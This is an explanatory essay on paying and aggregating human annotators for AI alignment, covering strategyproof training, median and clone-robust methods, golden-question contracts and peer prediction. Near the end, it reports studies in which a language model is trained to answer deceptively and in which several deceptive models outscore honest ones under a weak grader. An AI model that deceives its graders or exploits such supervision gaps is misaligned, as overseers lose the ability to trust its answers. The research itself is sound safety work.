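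$$\mathbb E\bigl[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\bigr]\ge\mathbb E\bigl[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\bigr]$$

whatever the others report. If lying can improve i's result by at most ε, the method is ε-strategyproof.

Methods that maximise the labellers' total satisfaction fail this test. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, two labellers care about different qualities. Suppose Ana cares only about privacy and Dan only about detail, and the developer can choose between two models. Model A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and Model B scores 0.75 on privacy and 0 on detail.

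| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Dan's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ana's value if she pretends to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer then calculates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Dan are both honest, the developer chooses A. If Ana pretends that she dislikes detail as much as she likes privacy, the developer chooses B, and Ana gains 0.25 while Dan loses 0.5. Choosing the model that is best for the least satisfied labeller doesn't solve the problem, since Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for that rule.

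Labellers who only pick the better of two answers can still exaggerate, because the training method infers how strong a preference is from how consistent it is. Under the usual formula, someone who picks the more private answer 95 per cent of the time appears to care about seven times as much as someone who does so 60 per cent of the time. In the worst case, one exaggerating labeller can replace a model close to the best possible with one that is almost worthless to the group. Suppose everyone else strongly prefers one model, while Ana very slightly prefers another that also has some feature nobody cares about. She can get the model she prefers by pretending to care enormously about that feature.

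### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction among k labellers. The proof treats possible models as candidates in an election and applies a classic voting theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule for three or more candidates must give one voter full control, restrict the choice to two fixed candidates, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

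Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, a compromise worth just under 1 to each. The compromise would produce a total value of nearly 10, while a method that follows one labeller, chosen in advance or at random, produces about 1.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled training can come close to such a random choice. They assume that each labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The effect on each labeller's welfare is then the same as if the developer settled every new comparison by picking a random labeller and following that person's choice. If labellers always choose the answer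 they prefer, with no randomness from which to infer how strongly they prefer it, pooled training becomes strategyproof, because a false answer only makes the model more likely to do what the labeller dislikes.

In Ana and Dan's example, the model would behave like B half the time and like A the other half. Ana would get 0.625 on average and Dan 0.25, for a total of 0.875, compared with 1 from always using A. The loss can be much larger when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit. In their four datasets of real choices (kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems), the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the best total. But on the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 annotators were worse off than with a model that chose at random.

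Strategyproofness also assumes a fixed set of labellers. If all labellers answer the same number of questions, each one's influence equals their share of the labels. If Ana opens a second account and answers truthfully from both, the model behaves like B two thirds of the time, and her average result rises to 0.667.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the 1/k limit by assuming more about the available models. They estimate how much weight each labeller gives each feature of an answer, then take the median weight for each feature. Suppose three labellers give legal disclaimers weights of −3, −1 and 4. The average is 0 and the median is −1. If the third labeller claims a weight of 40, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at −1.

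The full method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for errors in the estimates. It calculates a range of plausible weights for each labeller, finds every median that could result, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that developers can adjust each feature independently. If the estimates are also exact, the developer only has to turn each feature fully up or down, depending on the sign of its median, and no labeller can gain by lying. The independence assumption fails in Ana and Dan's example, where more privacy means less detail, and many real choices involve the same kind of trade-off.

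Because the estimates are uncertain, labellers can still gain a little by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κᵢ is smaller when labeller i's comparisons cover the full range of possible models. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves this limit.

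The model's shortfall from the best possible total has two parts. One comes from using medians instead of averages and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of labellers. The other comes from estimation errors and grows in proportion to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller supplies. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

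The method doesn't protect against extra accounts. If the labeller with a weight of 4 opens two more, the five weights are −3, −1, 4, 4 and 4. The median becomes 4, and the model starts adding disclaimers that two of the three people dislike.

### Near-duplicate answers

People can also influence a model through the answers they supply for comparison. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that standard training is vulnerable to clones, or nearly identical answers. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so adding clones of one answer can change how the others rank.

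For example, suppose people prefer answer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 75 per cent. A's average win rate is 60 per cent and B's is 57.5, so A ranks first. If somebody adds a copy of C, B moves into first place even though nobody's opinion has changed. A's average stays at 60 per cent, but B's rises to 63.3 because its 75 per cent win rate against C now counts twice.

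Procaccia and colleagues reduce the weight of answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and weight it by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

In their illustration, the space is a unit square, and three answers sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third answer at (0.9,1) changes the weights as follows.

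| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near copy at (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The original and its copy together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy changes the reward model very little if people value similar answers similarly and the data reflects the population's real preferences.

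These weights work for training but would be a poor basis for pay. The copy gets 94 per cent of the pair's combined weight because it is slightly closer to the empty part of the square. If pay were divided this way, Cal could take most of Ana's pay by changing a few of her words.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three groups of annotators, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding clones changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. The weighted method's scores stayed about the same. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, so it doesn't show how often clones distort real training data.

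The weights also don't stop people from voting more than once. If Ana submits the same judgement from ten accounts, the number of distinct answers stays the same, but the recorded win rate changes. A developer would need to control both how many versions of an answer enter the data and how many times each person can vote on them.

### When pay and influence work together

Marginal-contribution pay can discourage labellers from steering the model if the payer measures value by other people's preferences. In the example of Ana and Dan, training on Dan's labels alone would produce model A, which gives him 0.5. If Ana lies, the developer switches to model B and Dan gets nothing. If the payer charges Ana for Dan's loss, she pays 0.5, twice what she gains from the switch. The VCG auction uses the same principle, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals to apply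 it to fine-tuning.

The developer has to actually collect the charge, though. If Ana is honest, her marginal contribution to Dan's satisfaction is 0, because the developer would have chosen A anyway. If the developer never charges her, she also earns 0 when she lies, and she keeps the 0.25 she gains from the new model. Deducting the loss from her other bonuses would help only if she couldn't switch to a new account.

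When labellers' own choices are used to test the model, they can earn more by steering it towards their views. Suppose v is the model's accuracy at predicting comparisons that the developer has set aside, and only Ana labels questions about a certain religion. The model predicts her choices on these questions correctly 50 per cent of the time without her labels in the training data, and 90 per cent of the time with them. She gets credit for the whole improvement whether her answers are sincere or part of a campaign, as long as they are consistent. Testing on other people's labels would remove this reward, but it could underpay someone whose honest view is unusual.

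Developers may strengthen the effect by sending more work to people with high measured contributions. The strategyproof result for pooled training requires that labellers' answers don't affect their share of the labels. If a high score brings more tasks, Ana has a reason to give whatever answers raise her score now so that she can steer the model later.

A rule that removes the profit from extra accounts may not deter someone who wants influence over the model. When Ana and Dan explain the same 60-point flaw, Ana earns 30 points under raw Banzhaf pay with one account or two, and 22.5 with three. The second account gives her more influence without lowering her pay. The third lowers it by only 7.5 points, which she may accept if she cares enough about how the model handles privacy.

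Low pay could also change who takes part. Payment rules that resist copying give people who work for money little reason to report widely shared findings, but people who want to steer the model would still report them for almost nothing. On contested questions, a developer may therefore do better to pay for work, through a wage or a contract for effort, and to limit each verified person's share of the labels.

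## Paying annotators by checks, contracts and agreement with peers

Under a contract that pays for effort, the developer does not have to measure how much each annotator's work adds to the model, but it still has to find out whether the annotator made the effort. It can compare the work with known answers or with other annotators' answers for the same item. Annotators can then aim to do well on whichever comparison the developer uses.

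### Checking whether an annotator was careful

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can't judge one annotator by the finished model, because the training data mixes the work of many people and machines. It models an annotator who reads each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks an answer at random. The annotator chooses η, and the company can't see it.

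An expert can label some of the same comparisons and count how often the annotator agrees. The trouble is that careful people also disagree. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. The two then agree at a rate of

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},$$

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over the comparisons. Suppose that in every comparison one answer appeals to three quarters of careful people, experts included, so that c̄ is 0.25. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 62.5 per cent of the time, and one who is careful four times in five agrees 60 per cent of the time. Even after 400 checks, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 2.4 points, so the company could hardly tell these two people apart.

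On three of the four preference datasets in the study, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reach a tolerable error rate. If each annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, experts would have to repeat much of the work, and the company might as well have them do the labelling.

A cheaper check is to show the annotator some comparisons twice. If a careful person repeats their first choice 99 per cent of the time, the always-careful annotator scores 99 per cent and the other one about 89, a gap that is much easier to detect. Annotators with unusual tastes aren't penalized, because they only have to agree with themselves. But these figures rest on the assumption that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

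### A bonus for passing a test

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that many companies would recognise. The company mixes n test questions with known answers into the ordinary work, uses the replies to estimate the annotator's quality, and pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a threshold. The annotator knows the contract and chooses how hard to work by weighing the bonus against the effort.

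A good annotator can still fail by bad luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. The company's loss from not seeing quality directly therefore depends on how uncertain the bonus is. If an annotator's quality stays a fixed distance above the threshold, the chance of failing falls exponentially as n grows, so this uncertainty should soon vanish.

In practice, the annotator won't keep that distance. A longer test is more accurate, so a smaller safety margin is enough, and the annotator saves effort by moving closer to the threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best bonus contract, the company's loss shrinks only at the rate

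$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\right),$$

where Θ means "in proportion to, apart from constant factors".

One case in the proof is simple enough to work out in numbers. Suppose Ana's score on each test question varies around her true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and she earns the bonus if her average score reaches the threshold. Suppose also that the bonus would just make up for the effort of raising her quality by 1 point.

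| Test questions | Margin Ana chooses | Chance she misses the bonus | Chance if she kept her margin from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | 0.0001% |

If Ana kept a fixed margin, 400 questions would make failure almost impossible. Because she adjusts it, going from 100 questions to 400 cuts her risk by only a little more than half. The company can raise the threshold to get the quality it wants, but that won't make her risk fall any faster as it adds questions.

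Paying for each check passed works better than a threshold bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that when pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the company's loss shrinks at the rate Θ(1/n), and that no other contract can improve on this rate. Four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter. One advantage of the bonus, according to Liu and colleagues, is that its threshold gives the company clearer control over the quality annotators choose.

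### Choosing and exploiting test questions

A test question needs an answer that careful people agree on, and it has to look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues find such questions by taking the comparisons where an existing reward model is most certain which answer people prefer. They suggest that human experts then filter the list. In the tenth of cases where the model was most confident, it agreed with the recorded preference more than 90 per cent of the time on most of six preference datasets.

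They tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two responses each time. Two of the comparisons were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For 45 people, the test questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

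| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, although 45 people with seven questions each is a small sample. Since both groups could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't test whether a bonus makes people work harder. Two questions are also too few for real use. Someone who guesses without reading passes both a quarter of the time, so their expected pay is 1.125 times the base, three quarters of what a careful person gets. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred.

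If annotators can recognise the test questions, they can work carefully on those and guess the rest. An annotator who spots all 50 test questions in a batch of 1,000 earns the bonus for a twentieth of the effort. Survey-style questions are easy to recognise because they contain an instruction, but annotators can also find disguised ones by comparing notes. Suppose 200 people each label 95 ordinary comparisons, with three people assigned to each comparison, and all 200 also answer the same five test questions. Ana and Dan will on average share only one ordinary comparison, so about five of every six items they have in common are test questions. Ana could do the same alone with a second account. Drawing the test questions from a large pool that changes often would make this harder, because two people would rarely see the same one.

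### Predicting what a peer will write

Most rationales have no known correct answer to test against. Peer prediction instead pays people according to how well their report predicts somebody else's report on the same item. The idea dates from 2005, but for a long time it worked only for simple reports such as ratings, because the payer has to know how likely each report makes every other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get these probabilities from a language model, which can estimate how likely one text is given another. If Ana writes xᵢ and Dan writes xⱼ, Ana's score is

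$$s_i=\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}\bigl[x_j\mid x_i\bigr].$$

The payer multiplies the score by a positive rate and adds a constant, so that pay need not be negative.

To see why honesty can pay, suppose an assistant's answer contains a leak, and consider only whether Dan's report mentions it. Without any information from Ana, the model predicts that he will with probability 0.2. This rises to 0.8 if Ana describes a leak and falls to 0.05 if she says there is none. Ana has seen the leak, and the model's predictions are accurate, so she also expects Dan to mention it with probability 0.8.

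| Ana's report | Model's probability that Dan mentions the leak | Ana's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the leak | 0.8 | −0.50 |
| Vague | 0.2 | −1.33 |
| Says there is no leak | 0.05 | −2.41 |

A confident wrong prediction lowers the logarithm so much that Ana does best when the model's prediction matches what she really expects. Lu and colleagues prove that if the model is accurate enough, and Dan works hard and reports honestly, Ana can gain at most a little by lying or slacking. The payer also has to set the rate high enough to cover her effort, and the rate must be higher when the two reports have less in common.

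A vague review can still help predict some of a peer's words. A reviewer who has read only the abstract of a machine-learning paper can mention training and loss functions, and the peer probably will too. Lu and colleagues therefore also propose a version that gives the model a synopsis of the item, such as the abstract, along with Ana's report. A report that only repeats the synopsis then does almost nothing to improve the prediction.

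They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, and on nearly 200,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Before scoring the reviews, they had a language model rewrite them in a standard form, so that a shared writing style wouldn't count as agreement. Average scores fell when they swapped a review for one of a different paper or restaurant, and when they deleted every other sentence.

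### Machine-written reports

Peer prediction might help against contributors who pass off a chatbot's work as their own. OpenAI contractors reportedly lost their jobs for using AI, which suggests that some annotators try this, though we can't tell from dismissals how common it is. Lu and colleagues point out that length, relevance and good grammar no longer distinguish an informed review from a machine-written one.

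They replaced human conference reviews with ones that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote after reading the paper, and scored each against a human peer's review. The average score fell by 10.0 for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. In a second version of the score, which used the abstract as a synopsis, it fell by 9.2 and 5.4. The two versions use different scales, so the drops are meaningful only relative to the standard deviation of individual results, which was about 20 in the basic version and 14 to 15 with the synopsis. If the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did, a GPT-4 review would outscore the human review it replaced about 44 per cent of the time in the basic version and 36 per cent with the synopsis.

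A gap that small is enough to reward human effort on average over many reviews, but it can't identify who wrote a particular one. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one could close or reverse the gap.

The experiment always compared the machine's review with a human's. If Ana and Dan both ask the same chatbot for a rationale, their reports will probably resemble each other more than two honest ones would, and both could score well without contacting each other. A payer could give the scoring model a chatbot's rationale as the synopsis, so that people earn money only for what the chatbot wouldn't have written, but nobody has tested this.

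Test questions offer little protection here. If a reward model predicts the answer with certainty, a good chatbot will usually get it right too, so a contributor could have a chatbot answer the whole batch and collect the bonus.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models that answer the same question. They call the model they are scoring the source, another model that answered the question the target, and the model that makes the predictions the expert. The source's score is

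$$\log\Pr\bigl[A_t\mid A_s\bigr]-\log\Pr\bigl[A_t\bigr],$$

where Aₛ and Aₜ are the source's and the target's answers. The score adds up over all targets and experts. Subtracting the second term, which the source can't affect, makes an uninformative answer worth zero. In the example of the leak, Ana earns log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 if she describes it and Dan mentions it too.

When everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no one earns more in any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for people or models with different beliefs, if the groups of participants and experts are large and varied.

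Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer deceptively. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better as a training signal than direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a lie misleads a weak expert more because it relies on the source, while a strong one can work out much of the answer by itself.

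The method was much less reliable on some subjects. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Agreement may be an equally poor guide for the many rationales that concern taste, manners or contested values.

### Copying, collusion and extra accounts

Peer prediction makes honesty the best choice only if the others are honest, whereas the strategyproof training methods described earlier make it the best choice whatever other people do. Suppose Dan never reads the answers and always writes that there is no leak. Under the first formula, Ana then scores −0.05 if she agrees with him and −1.61 if she reports the leak she saw. If all the annotators expect the others to be lazy, they all have a reason to write the same empty rationale.

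People can also coordinate on purpose. Ana and Dan could agree to criticise the first person named in every answer. Their reports would then predict each other well, and because the person named changes from item to item, the criticism would look like a real observation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study sophisticated manipulation of this kind.

Qiu and colleagues ran a small test with four models, some of them instructed to deceive. With one expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when only one model was deceptive, but better when two or more were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The deceptive models didn't plan together, so the test is weak evidence about people who do.

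Annotators can also profit by copying. If Cal submits Ana's rationale as his own, he scores as well as she does against Dan's, much as Bittensor's validators profited by copying the consensus. If the payer happens to score Cal against Ana, he does far better. A distinctive paragraph with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing might become 90 per cent likely once the model is given the same paragraph, which would earn Cal log 900, or 6.8, instead of 1.39.

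Extra accounts take money from the payer here, rather than from other annotators as under the Shapley value, because there is no fixed total to divide. If Ana reviews the same item from two accounts and the payer scores both against Dan, she doubles her pay and Dan loses nothing. If the payer scores her accounts against each other, she can make them agree and get paid without reading the item.

The theorems exclude all these cases by assuming that each participant forms their own view of the item, independently of the others once the item is fixed, and decides what to report from that view alone. A payer can approximate these conditions by using sealed rounds and choosing each person's peers at random from a large group. The payer also needs reliable identities, so that it never gives one person the same item twice or scores them against themselves.

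### A reviewer who is right when everyone else is wrong

Suppose ten reviewers read an assistant's medical answer. Ana notices that it recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, but the other nine call the answer safe. Fixing the flaw is worth 60 points.

If v can detect the flaw, Ana earns the full 60 under leave-one-out credit, the Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value, because only she found it. If v measures how well the model predicts the other nine reviewers' choices, training on Ana's label could lower v and make her credit negative. The payer would need a test built from better evidence, such as a pharmacist's judgement.

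Under a test-question contract, Ana earns the same as the nine people who missed the danger. Reporting it doesn't change her pay, so she has little reason to spend an hour checking drug interactions. She could lose her bonus if this comparison is a test question, since a reward model trained on other people's oversights may be confidently wrong. An expert who also misses the danger would mark her down. Checking her consistency on repeated comparisons wouldn't penalize her, because she would give the same verdict twice.

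Peer prediction can penalize Ana for her warning. Suppose the scoring model treats the danger, like the leak in the earlier example, as something most reviewers would notice. After Ana's warning, the model predicts a similar one from Dan. When he calls the answer safe, she scores log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 by the second formula. If she had also called it safe, she would have scored 0.17.

A better model would predict that most reviewers miss such flaws. Suppose it gives Dan a 2 per cent chance of mentioning the danger before Ana reports it and a 10 per cent chance afterwards, and both figures are right. Honesty is again her best choice, with an expected score of 0.08, compared with −0.01 for calling the answer safe. But reporting an easily noticed leak would bring her an expected 0.83, about ten times as much. If nobody else could ever spot the danger, her report would not help predict theirs,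 and its expected score would be zero. Marginal-contribution pay instead gives more for reporting dangers that others are likely to miss.

Ana may do better by explaining her label. Qiu and colleagues note that people who get a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. If Ana explains that the combination is dangerous but that most reviewers will accept it because each dose is normal, the model can correctly predict that Dan will call the answer safe. A bare label can't convey this, so written rationales give a lone reviewer a better chance. However, Cal could invent a danger in a harmless answer, add that most people will overlook it, and score just as well. To tell the two apart, the payer would have to check the medical facts, which peer prediction was meant to avoid.
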